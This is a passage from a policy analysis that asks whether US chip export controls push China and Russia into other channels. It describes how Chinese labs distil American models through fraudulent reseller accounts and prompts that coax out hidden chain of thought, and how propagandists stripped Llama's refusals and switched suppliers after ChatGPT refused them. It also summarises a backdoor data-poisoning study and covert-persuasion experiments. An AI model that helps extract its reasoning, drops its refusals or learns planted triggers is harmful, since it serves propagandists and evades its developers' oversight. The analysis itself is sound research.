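China's own chipmakers can't fill the gap soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips by the performance of each and estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve a good deal by 2030 but think export controls limit its main ways of scaling up. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images to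 estimate that it has roughly 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and they expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that the number for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Since 2024, American authorities have also been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), the inquiry is part of a broader one into foreign companies suspected of diverting chips to China. The existence of an investigation does not establish that Megaspeed diverted any. Because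 the top of the 2024 range is more than ten times the bottom, any estimate of what the controls prevented needs a wide margin for smuggling.

Renting chips abroad was easier and, until November 2026, largely legal. KIberblick cites reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in the development of Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Chinese companies responded quickly to the threat of a new rule. On November 12, four days before BIS acted, Reuters reported that they were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity overseas. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story rests on three unnamed people, and that one large cloud provider had only discussed the idea internally. The week before the Reuters story, Hess's *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*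 (2026) reported that Moonshot had already begun looking in Europe for capacity from neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

Renting therefore fits the timing check fairly well, because companies moved as the rule approached. Evidence of displacement into influence operations should show some comparable link to a change in the controls, though few people would expect those operations to respond within days.

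Chinese-made chips are the slowest alternative and the one with the most lasting effect. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up 86%, according to IDC figures that AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) takes from Reuters. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, describes Chinese suppliers passing half of the market. Chip counts overstate their position because their chips are weaker, and Nvidia still dominates the training of the most capable models.

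Some of this shift would have happened anyway. China was funding its chip industry years before the controls, and in 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips that the US still allowed. The part of the shift that the controls caused uses some of the money that the state in the earlier budget example could have moved to other channels.

### Theft of chip technology

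Theft is harder to date than purchases, but the best-known cases began before the October 2022 controls. In 2020 the Taiwanese security company CyCraft reported that hackers it linked to China had targeted at least seven Taiwanese chip companies over the previous two years. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying files in May 2022, and an American jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Neither case can be a response to the October controls, although China already faced narrower restrictions on chip equipment and on sales to Huawei.

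A later campaign is more plausibly linked to the controls. The security company Proofpoint reported in July 2025 that three hacking groups aligned with China had sent malicious emails to Taiwanese chip companies and to people who analyse the industry, mostly between March and June of that year. Proofpoint's researchers thought the likely motive was China's wish to supply its own chips, particularly given export controls. This explanation is reasonable and agrees with Yoo and Lee's finding on sanctions and espionage. But one company's observations over a few months can't show whether the total number of attacks rose, and a company that starts looking for attacks on chipmakers will find more of them even if the total hasn't changed.

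Even if the total did rise, stealing chip designs counts as circumventing the controls unless the hackers use their access to do more than steal, such as sabotaging a factory.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires only the ability to ask the stronger model questions, not access to its parameters, which companies guard closely. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how Chinese labs do this with American models.

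Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, so a lab starts by getting access through "transfer stations", resellers that hold many accounts and route requests through servers in places such as Hong Kong and Singapore. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When the American company closes an account, the operators replace it. They also mix the lab's requests with those of ordinary customers to make the pattern harder to see. CNAS found one reseller that lists a "ban cost" among its normal operating expenses.

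With the accounts in place, the lab sends large numbers of tasks, such as programming problems, and saves the answers. It designs some prompts to trick the model into revealing its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that American companies usually hide. The lab can then use the stronger model to check the collected material for mistakes and duplicates.

The lab then trains its own model. In supervised fine-tuning, it adjusts the model until it reproduces the good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts hard problems and gets a reward for success, which strengthens whatever approach worked. A short program can check a sum, but judging whether a model has correctly moved a whole codebase into another programming language takes a very capable grader, and the lab can use the American model for that as well. Each improvement lets the lab's model solve more problems in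 the next round, so the gains compound.

### How much the labs took

Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had made a combined total of more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that these used 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The practice seems to have grown since. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone.

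CNAS compares this volume with DeepSeek's fine-tuning data for R1, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens, and says that a third of the Claude tokens would exceed it "by orders of magnitude". A third is between 50 billion and 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. An equal split also overstates DeepSeek's share, because Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's share would be less than 4 billion tokens, fewer than it used for R1.

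Distillation directly saves little compute. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses. If Claude used 100 billion parameters per token (an illustrative figure), writing 400 billion tokens would take 8 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of a 10^26-operation training run. Distillation saves more on research, because a lab that copies good solutions can skip many of the failed experiments that led to them and needs fewer human experts to write examples. CNAS notes that China has few companies that supply such expert data, which suggests that its labs are getting the data some other way.

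Nobody knows how much distillation improved the Chinese models, as CNAS acknowledges. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Comparing finished models can't settle the question. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, but that could be because labs copied the skills that are easiest to copy or because they worked hardest on the most marketable ones. Without a direct measurement, CNAS argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would not go to this trouble for nothing. That shows the labs expect a gain, but the gain needn't be large, since accounts and tokens are cheap compared with chips.

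### The Chinese defence

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with American officials in July 2026. They are right that the technique is standard, since the Allen Institute used it for its Olmo 3 model and OpenAI sells tools for it. The American complaint is about permission, because the terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors, and the Chinese labs used false accounts to gain access. *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that US officials have also warned that some forms of distillation could violate intellectual property protections.

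In the same Reuters article, one unnamed American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has an interest in its answer. The second view seems safer, because nobody has made the measurement needed to show that distillation is the main cause.

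It is also unclear how much of the distillation is a response to the chip controls. Any lab that is behind has a reason to learn from the leader's model, whether or not it is short of chips. If Chinese labs would have copied Claude anyway, only the extra copying caused by the chip shortage reduces the benefit of the controls.

### Counting circumvention once

Rented chips, domestically made chips and distilled models are ways around the restriction, just as smuggled chips are. Each should therefore count only once, as a reduction in the restriction's benefit.

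Suppose a watertight restriction would prevent 100 units of harm, circumvention gives back 40, and influence operations grow by 6 because of the restriction.

| | Counted correctly | Circumvention also counted as displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm a watertight rule would prevent | 100 | 100 |
| Harm that circumvention gives back | 40 | 40 |
| Harm prevented | 60 | 60 |
| Extra harm in other channels | 6 | 46 |
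| Displacement rate | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| Net benefit | 54 | 14 |

The double count makes a fairly good policy look almost useless. An analyst might avoid it by subtracting all 46 from 100 once, which gives the right net benefit of 54, but calling the whole 46 displacement would still lead to the wrong remedy. Better enforcement reduces circumvention, but it doesn't directly reduce displacement and could even increase it, as the earlier budget example showed.

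### Rare earths and other retaliation

China has retaliated mostly with export controls of its own. In July 2023 it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, would need licences. On December 3, 2024, one day after Washington announced another round of chip controls, China banned exports of both metals to the United States.

China's strongest measures concern rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for cars, weapons and chipmaking machines. China refines about nine tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to President Trump's tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. The following month, Ford stopped a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked magnets. Because China was responding to tariffs, an assessment of the chip controls shouldn't count the disruption from these licences.

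The October 2025 round is easier to count as a response to the chip controls. On September 29, BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it, which affected many Chinese technology firms. Ten days later, China announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It would review applications case by case when the use was advanced chips. At the end of October, Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and each side agreed to suspend its new rule for a year.

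This retaliation harmed the United States and also secured the suspension of an American restriction. To that extent, China got around the restriction by negotiating, and an assessment should count both the damage from the shortages and the smaller benefit of the weakened restriction. China has threatened further retaliation. The day after BIS released the November 2026 rule, Beijing condemned it and promised "necessary measures", as CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) reported.

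Lutscher's reasoning about cyberattacks suggests that rare-earth controls are a much better way to retaliate than covert propaganda, because they are public, quick to impose and easy to trade away. A government that can use such controls has less need to retaliate covertly, which is another reason to expect little retaliation through influence operations.

### What happened when two routes narrowed

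In late November 2026, two of the ways Chinese labs could work around the chip controls became harder to use. American companies had improved their safeguards against distillation, and the BIS rule on rented chips had just taken effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), published in The Business Times, reports what people familiar with two Chinese labs told Reuters about the effects.

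Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person said the safeguards were partly to blame. The lab still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person thought the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases and expected that gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Its next model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around mid-2027.

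If these accounts are right, chip controls can have more effect once labs lose the option of renting the chips or copying the answers of models that use them. Chinese labs went on releasing strong models for years while the controls kept most advanced chips out of China. This looked like evidence that the chips didn't matter much, but labs with those options could still benefit from the chips.

The evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. It comes from a few anonymous people, and only one of them gave a cause for Z.AI's delay. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind the lab's most recent release, and projects of that size run late for ordinary reasons. The delay also began before the BIS rule could have had much effect, so it can't be attributed to that rule. Moonshot's doubled interval is a forecast that assumes it loses all its overseas compute,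 but the rule still allows licences and small rentals. The Business Times also reported that some data-centre companies in Asia were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese business, so they seem to expect a real loss.

The labs' next steps are better evidence on displacement. According to Constantin, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, searched harder for European capacity and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI had already switched on part of its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips, and it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model whose design it says matches models three or four times the size. All of these are ways to keep building AI models. We would expect this from the airport research, since hijackers turned first to crimes that used similar skills for the same purpose.

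The reports show that the people and money most directly affected by the chip controls stayed in AI development. They don't rule out a separate government decision to do more in cheaper channels such as influence operations, because nobody would learn a Chinese intelligence service's plans by asking staff at the companies Moonshot and Z.AI.

### Whether the controls bind

Some critics argue that the controls fail to achieve their aim. In *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), Gupta, Walker and Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley showed that the Chinese company Tencent was running its Hunyuan-Large model on H20 chips, which were legal to buy at the time. They concluded that better software was eroding the advantage the controls were meant to protect. In *DeepSeek Shows the Limits of US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), written for the Brookings Institution, John Villasenor similarly argued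 that scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

DeepSeek's technical report supports Villasenor to a point. The company trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, whose slower connections had kept them within the 2022 limits. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, which made good use of the limited connections. That looks like a direct response to the restriction. But the H800 was legal until October 2023, so V3 is better evidence of a gap in the first version of the rules than of what a lab can do without good chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American labs with far more chips could use them too.

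Chinese developers have described the controls as a real constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He may have had reasons to exaggerate the difficulty, but companies across the industry would not look for chips in Johor and Europe, or pay for thousands of fake accounts, if the controls did not hinder them. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* described developers as facing trouble with both chips and accounts at once.

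Kaplan's disclosure in December 2026 is the critics' best evidence. He reported training runs of under 10^26 operations and wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. If better methods matter more than more chips, a state with few chips can still make substantial progress. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent because finding better methods takes many experiments, and experiments need chips. The controls are therefore more likely to slow a lab's research than to prevent any one training run.

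By a rough calculation, a sevenfold shortage of compute sets Chinese labs back about 13 months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, and 6^1.09 is about 7. This assumes that new methods reach both countries at the same time. If Chinese labs get them late, the lag is longer, while rented chips and distillation shorten it. A delay of around a year is much less than supporters of the controls once hoped, but it could matter a good deal if the capability is dangerous and defenders use the time.

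Improving efficiency is the only Chinese response described here that could add harm in other channels. If the controls led Chinese engineers to make capable models cheaper to run sooner than they otherwise would have, anyone who uses those models benefits, including propagandists and hackers. Calling this displacement requires evidence that the controls brought the savings forward. The cost of a given capability has been falling quickly for developers with plenty of chips, so most of the savings would probably have come anyway.

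## Test the influence-operations channel

Based on the research on past sanctions, the starting estimate for displacement into influence operations is zero, and it should be revised in light of evidence about a particular state. A good deal of evidence is now available for Russia and China, including leaked documents, records of accounts that OpenAI banned, and large experiments on how well AI persuades people.

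### What CopyCop runs on

CopyCop is a Russian network of fake news websites. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted more than 300 sites the network had set up that year, many of them posing as local newspapers. Recorded Future's analysts think John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Moscow, very likely runs them with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Dougan denies it. The sites mostly carry real news stories that an AI model has rewritten with a pro-Russian slant. Now and then they publish an invented scandal, which friendly social media accounts spread.

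The analysts think the model is probably the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, altered so that it no longer refuses requests. One article contained stray model output giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, and Dougan has spoken in public about an "uncensored" Llama. A television interview also showed a script of his that calls Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. The exact version is a guess, but the model is clearly small by current standards. Meta paid for the training, which took less than a hundredth of 10^26 operations.

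### The cost of 300 websites

Such a model needs very little hardware. In a benchmark by the hosting company GigaGPU, a compressed version of Llama 3 8B wrote 48 tokens a second on an RTX 4060, a gaming card that sells for about $300. At that speed, one card could write 4.1 million tokens a day, or about 5,200 articles of 600 words (roughly 800 tokens each). That is 17 articles a day for each of 300 sites. Reading the source articles and discarding bad drafts might halve that output.

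A state without any AI chips could also run a language model, though more slowly. Intel's *Meta Llama 3 Optimized CPU Inference with Hugging Face and PyTorch* describes running a compressed Llama 3 on a server's ordinary processor in about 10 gigabytes of memory. Altering a model can also take little memory. Lenovo estimates that retraining all of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 67 gigabytes of graphics memory, but that adjusting only a small set of added parameters takes 5 to 15.

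A rough annual budget for 300 sites might look like this. The figures are assumptions, meant only to show the proportions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computer with a gaming card | $1,500, replaced every three years | $500 |
| Electricity | 300 watts all year at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | $400 |
| Domain names | $15 for each site | $4,500 |
| Web hosting | $5 a month for each site | $18,000 |
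| Two staff | $40,000 each | $80,000 |
| Total | | $103,400 |

Computing makes up less than 1% of the operation's total cost. If chip controls made computing ten times as expensive, the operation would cost about 4% more. Compute restrictions therefore do almost nothing to weaken influence operations directly, and any state that wants to shift effort into them can do so.

The evidence from real operations fits this picture. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the GRU helped pay for the network's AI server, the rent on the apartment that housed it, and at least 100 websites. Other operators subscribe to commercial models. All Eyes on Wagner (2026) obtained the ChatGPT and Claude invoices of a man who runs influence campaigns in the Central African Republic for an organisation that Russia's foreign intelligence service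 controls.

Small models do have drawbacks. Recorded Future's analysts think that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's sites have published articles that still contained the model's remarks about the rewriting task. A larger model would make fewer of these mistakes, but an editor could also catch them by reading the articles before posting them.

### What a larger model would add

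A propagandist with a better model might use it to talk with people as well as to fill websites, because AI is most persuasive in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's size affects its persuasiveness. In the study, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 models and rated it again. The models differed more than ten-thousandfold in training compute. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

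Each tenfold increase in compute added about 1.59 percentage points of persuasion. If chip controls left a country's developers with a seventh of their rivals' compute, which is roughly China's position, their models would move opinion by about 1.3 points less per conversation (1.59 × log₁₀ 7). The average conversation in the study moved opinion by 9.4 points.

Later training mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, but that OpenAI had trained differently in the final stages, were 3.5 points apart in persuasive effect. The researchers also had Llama 3.1 8B write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the most persuasive. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the GPT-4o of August 2024.

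That result is a little less alarming because the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how far people changed their minds. A propagandist could probably use an open-weight model as the judge instead, but would still need thousands of people to argue with and question afterwards, and chip controls don't affect that requirement.

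More recent models can be more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them, but the models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

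The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A small model can also produce this volume. Even if it generated 12 candidate replies at every turn, an 8-billion-parameter model would need only about 5 × 10^20 operations to write its side of a million such conversations. A single H100 could do that in under three weeks. Scoring the candidates might multiply the compute several times, but the total would still be trivial for a state.

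These findings make influence operations more attractive to every government, so most of the resulting growth would happen even without compute restrictions. AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers went back to participants five to ten months later.

### Persuasion without a willing audience

Everyone in those experiments had agreed to a long conversation, usually about politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject naturally.

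On a yes-or-no version of the question, the covert campaign moved opinion by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. A finer measure showed a small covert effect, and Velez and colleagues point out that an effect that small could matter in a close election.

Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the treatment group's conversations, and 40% of the group never had such a conversation. People who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded than those who had fewer. Members of the treatment group were also more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

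One of the two models behind the chatbot was DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model. In a separate test using open conversations, it moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Chinese propagandists therefore already have a model that persuades well, and their difficulty is finding people who will talk to it.

A state could get around this by quietly steering a chatbot that millions of people already use. Serving that many people takes many chips, so a compute restriction would make this kind of influence harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists disinformation among the things that rented compute supports. Its argument is reasonable for chatbots but much weaker for fake accounts and websites.

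### Who sees the posts

Fake accounts have even more trouble finding an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes something close to a natural experiment. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

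The same report covers a Chinese unit that recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. At that rate, doubling the unit's output would add fewer than 150 posts with that level of engagement.

Some influence operations hardly need AI to produce their material. Fortune (2026) reported on the Burke Institute, a fake research body in a Russian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts OpenAI had banned. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were genuine academic work credited to the wrong authors.

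The operations that do reach people usually do so through someone else's audience. In October 2024, a fake video smearing the American vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz got nearly 5 million views on X in less than a day, according to a Washington Post investigation. Researchers at NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, thought Dougan's network might be behind its spread. Two smaller operations in OpenAI's February report had few followers of their own but placed articles in real news outlets in Argentina and several African countries.

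Money can buy some of this reach. The US Justice Department has accused the Russian state broadcaster RT of channelling hundreds of thousands of dollars to American influencers. Rybar's most ambitious proposal, which OpenAI found among the user's prompts, had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. But a government already spending billions on semiconductors could have paid for many such campaigns before the controls. The room check therefore counts against displacement, at least for operations that aim at a mass audience.

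Harassment is an exception, because it only has to reach its victim. OpenAI saw status reports in which a Chinese user described forged court documents, a fake obituary for a living dissident and thousands of false complaints meant to get critics' accounts suspended. In some of the reports, the user claimed that dissidents had stopped posting. View counts don't capture this harm, which is serious. The work takes a lot of labour, so more staff could do more of it. According to one report, a single province had 300 operators. But chip controls don't obviously free people for such work. The engineers they affect most have stayed in AI development, as the responses of Moonshot and Z.AI showed.

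### Operations that predate the controls

China was running large influence operations well before October 2022. The best known is Spamouflage, a network that floods platforms with posts favourable to Beijing. The research company Graphika described it in 2019, and in 2023 Meta attributed it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

In 2022, Spamouflage accounts attacked Lynas, an Australian company that planned to process rare earths in Texas, and then two other rare-earth companies, one Canadian and one American. The security company Mandiant reported the campaign in June 2022, more than three months before the chip controls. China was therefore already using these accounts against foreign companies in a strategic industry before the controls. It was also the world's dominant producer of rare earths, so a shortage of them can't explain the attacks.

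The Russian case is less clear. Western governments further restricted Russia's access to chips after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the leaked documents behind the Washington Post investigation show GRU payments to Dougan from that April. The timing fits displacement, but a country at war would also fund this kind of work, and the GRU officer was asking for stories about the war. Dougan's relationship with Valery Korovin, who heads the Moscow institute that worked with him, also predates the invasion. Korovin called the two of them "one team" in March 2021, and in June 2019 he had written to the defence ministry proposing an internet war against the United States.

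### When a model refuses

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report that plainly described the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help.

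The user called this sort of work "cyber special operations". The status reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm which models the teams used. It did find memes and hashtags matching the Takaichi campaign, but hardly anyone had seen them. The most popular YouTube video had four views, and the user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

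CopyCop had made a similar change the year before. In the spring of 2024, Dougan's sites began having trouble accessing Western AI systems. He asked for a server that could generate text without them, and the GRU helped pay for it.

In both cases, the operators switched suppliers when something blocked them, but they didn't move from one harmful channel to another. Takaichi was the target before and after ChatGPT refused, and CopyCop kept running the same kind of fake news site. Chip limits didn't cause the switch either. ChatGPT would have refused the Takaichi plan even if China could have bought every Nvidia chip, and the operators would have had the same reason to look elsewhere. They got around a company's safeguards, which is a reason to doubt how much those safeguards prevent but isn't evidence about the effects of chip controls.

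A new supplier could still add harm if it were better than the old one. NewsGuard reported that the reach of Dougan's network grew from 37.7 million views in May 2024 to 64 million by October, after the new server arrived. The second figure is a running total from September 2023. If the first is too, the network gained about 4.7 million views a month before May and 5.3 million a month afterwards. That is a small rise for the last months of an American presidential campaign, when interest in political scandals would probably grow anyway.

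Operators who can use open-weight models often still choose commercial ones. Those in the Central African Republic, for example, subscribed to ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's chips, so restricting chip shipments to China doesn't affect the people who use it. Russian developers also build on Chinese open-weight models because those models are available, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*.

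### The campaign against American data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes the operation most relevant to compute. OpenAI banned a group of accounts that probably belonged to staff at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The accounts posed as ordinary Americans and posted comments and cartoons claiming that data centres were driving up household electricity bills, often next to links to real news stories. A second group, which attacked American tariffs and technology policy, had ties to fake X accounts that falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

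Almost nobody noticed the campaign. OpenAI rated it Category One, the lowest of six levels on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. Operations in this category stay on one platform and do not spread beyond their own accounts. By contrast, CopyCop's stories routinely reach the third and fourth levels. OpenAI's finding that the campaign failed is more credible because the company has an interest in portraying opposition to data centres as foreign.

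The fake accounts making claims about ChatGPT became active in late 2025. OpenAI links the timing to President Trump's threat of an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and to a Communist Party meeting that made AI a national priority. An advocate of the displacement claim could point instead to the extension of the American trade blacklist on September 29. These events came within about a month of each other, so the timing alone doesn't establish which of them, if any, prompted the campaign.

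### The best case for displacement

World Finance's *Russia's other AI war* argues that Russia is short of advanced chips and has therefore "shifted focus" to shaping people's beliefs and AI systems' outputs, where the shortage matters far less. Part of that effort is planting material where Western models will pick it up, as the Pravda network of websites does. The article is right that influence operations are cheap for Russia, but it doesn't show that the chip shortage caused a shift. Its opening example is a Soviet propaganda film from 1972, which suggests that Moscow's interest in influence operations long predates the AI race.

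A better version of the argument is that a country behind in AI can catch up by speeding itself up or by slowing the leader down. Chip controls make speeding up more expensive, while slowing the leader down requires only that the leader build fewer data centres. Many Americans already object to data centres, and a covert campaign could strengthen their opposition. The campaign would cost little, and a government that hired a private company to run it could deny involvement.

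If delaying one large data centre by a year were worth $1 billion to Beijing, a $600,000 campaign to delay it would break even with about a 1 in 1,700 chance of success. Like the lost chips, a successful campaign would narrow the gap in compute, which ordinary propaganda about Ukraine or Taiwan doesn't do. The airport research found that attackers tended to choose substitutes that served the same end as the original.

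This explains well why a government might try such a campaign, but most of the explanation would hold without chip controls. Any country that is behind gains from slowing the leader, so the controls can only strengthen an existing motive. China also attacked foreign rare-earth companies when it led that industry, which suggests that it uses this tactic in important industries generally. Posts that hardly anyone reads may also not offer even a 1 in 1,700 chance.

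### Evidence that would confirm displacement

The most convincing evidence would be a document in which an official orders an influence campaign, or moves staff or money into one, because chips are scarce. Such a document could plausibly come to light, since other internal records have. The Washington Post reviewed more than 150 leaked documents about Dougan's network, and a careless ChatGPT user showed OpenAI a series of internal Chinese reports. The most prominent motives in the published accounts are the war in Ukraine, elections, dissidents and a foreign politician's criticism of Beijing.

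Without such a document, researchers would need to track staff and budgets over time instead of counting posts, because AI has made posts easier for everyone to produce. They could also compare the subjects of China's operations. Easier text production should increase attacks on both dissidents and American data centres. If only the attacks on data centres rose when the United States tightened the chip controls, and fell when it loosened them, easier text production couldn't be the reason. Tariffs and other disputes might still be, so the pattern would have to hold across several changes to the controls.

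Researchers can run this test properly on the November 2026 rule on rented chips because they can choose their measures before they know the results. If the rule displaces effort into influence operations, Chinese campaigns against American AI infrastructure should grow more during 2027 than Chinese campaigns against other American industries. The growth should also appear on platforms that have not increased their efforts to detect these campaigns.

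## Test the data-poisoning channel

Chatbots already have the kind of audience that fake accounts and websites struggle to find, so a state that gets its material into chatbot answers can reach people who would never visit its websites. World Finance's argument about displacement relies on this part of Russia's effort.

The term "data poisoning" covers three activities that work differently. A propagandist can plant text on web pages that developers later use to train models. If a model learns from the text, the developer may have to retrain it to remove the effect. A propagandist can also plant text for chatbots that search the web before they answer. This works only while the search finds the page, and the developer can block the site at any time. Finally, an attacker can plant a hidden trigger, which is training text that makes a model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears. Ordinary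 tests miss it because they don't contain the phrase. Anyone can watch chatbots retrieve propaganda, but the best evidence on hidden triggers comes from laboratories.

### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, poisoning larger models would take more planted text because they train on more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data to try to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

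The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

Within this range, then, an attacker doesn't need more poisoned documents when the target uses more compute. A developer who trains on 20 times as much text gets no protection from the extra text. The attacker also needs very little compute. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which the $300 gaming card from the CopyCop estimate could generate in about two and a half hours. On the need check, data poisoning doesn't depend on the restricted compute, so a state without advanced chips can use this channel as easily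 as any other state.

The experiment shows much less about attacks on deployed frontier models. Training its largest model took roughly 2 × 10^22 operations, a five-thousandth of 10^26, and the number of documents required could change at larger scales. Gibberish is also easy to teach, because a model has little other evidence about what should follow an arbitrary trigger, whereas a false story about Ukraine competes with thousands of accurate ones. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, which an outsider can't do. They also didn't test whether the trigger would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, although further training on clean text weakened a different trigger in a smaller test.

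### Getting into the data and staying there

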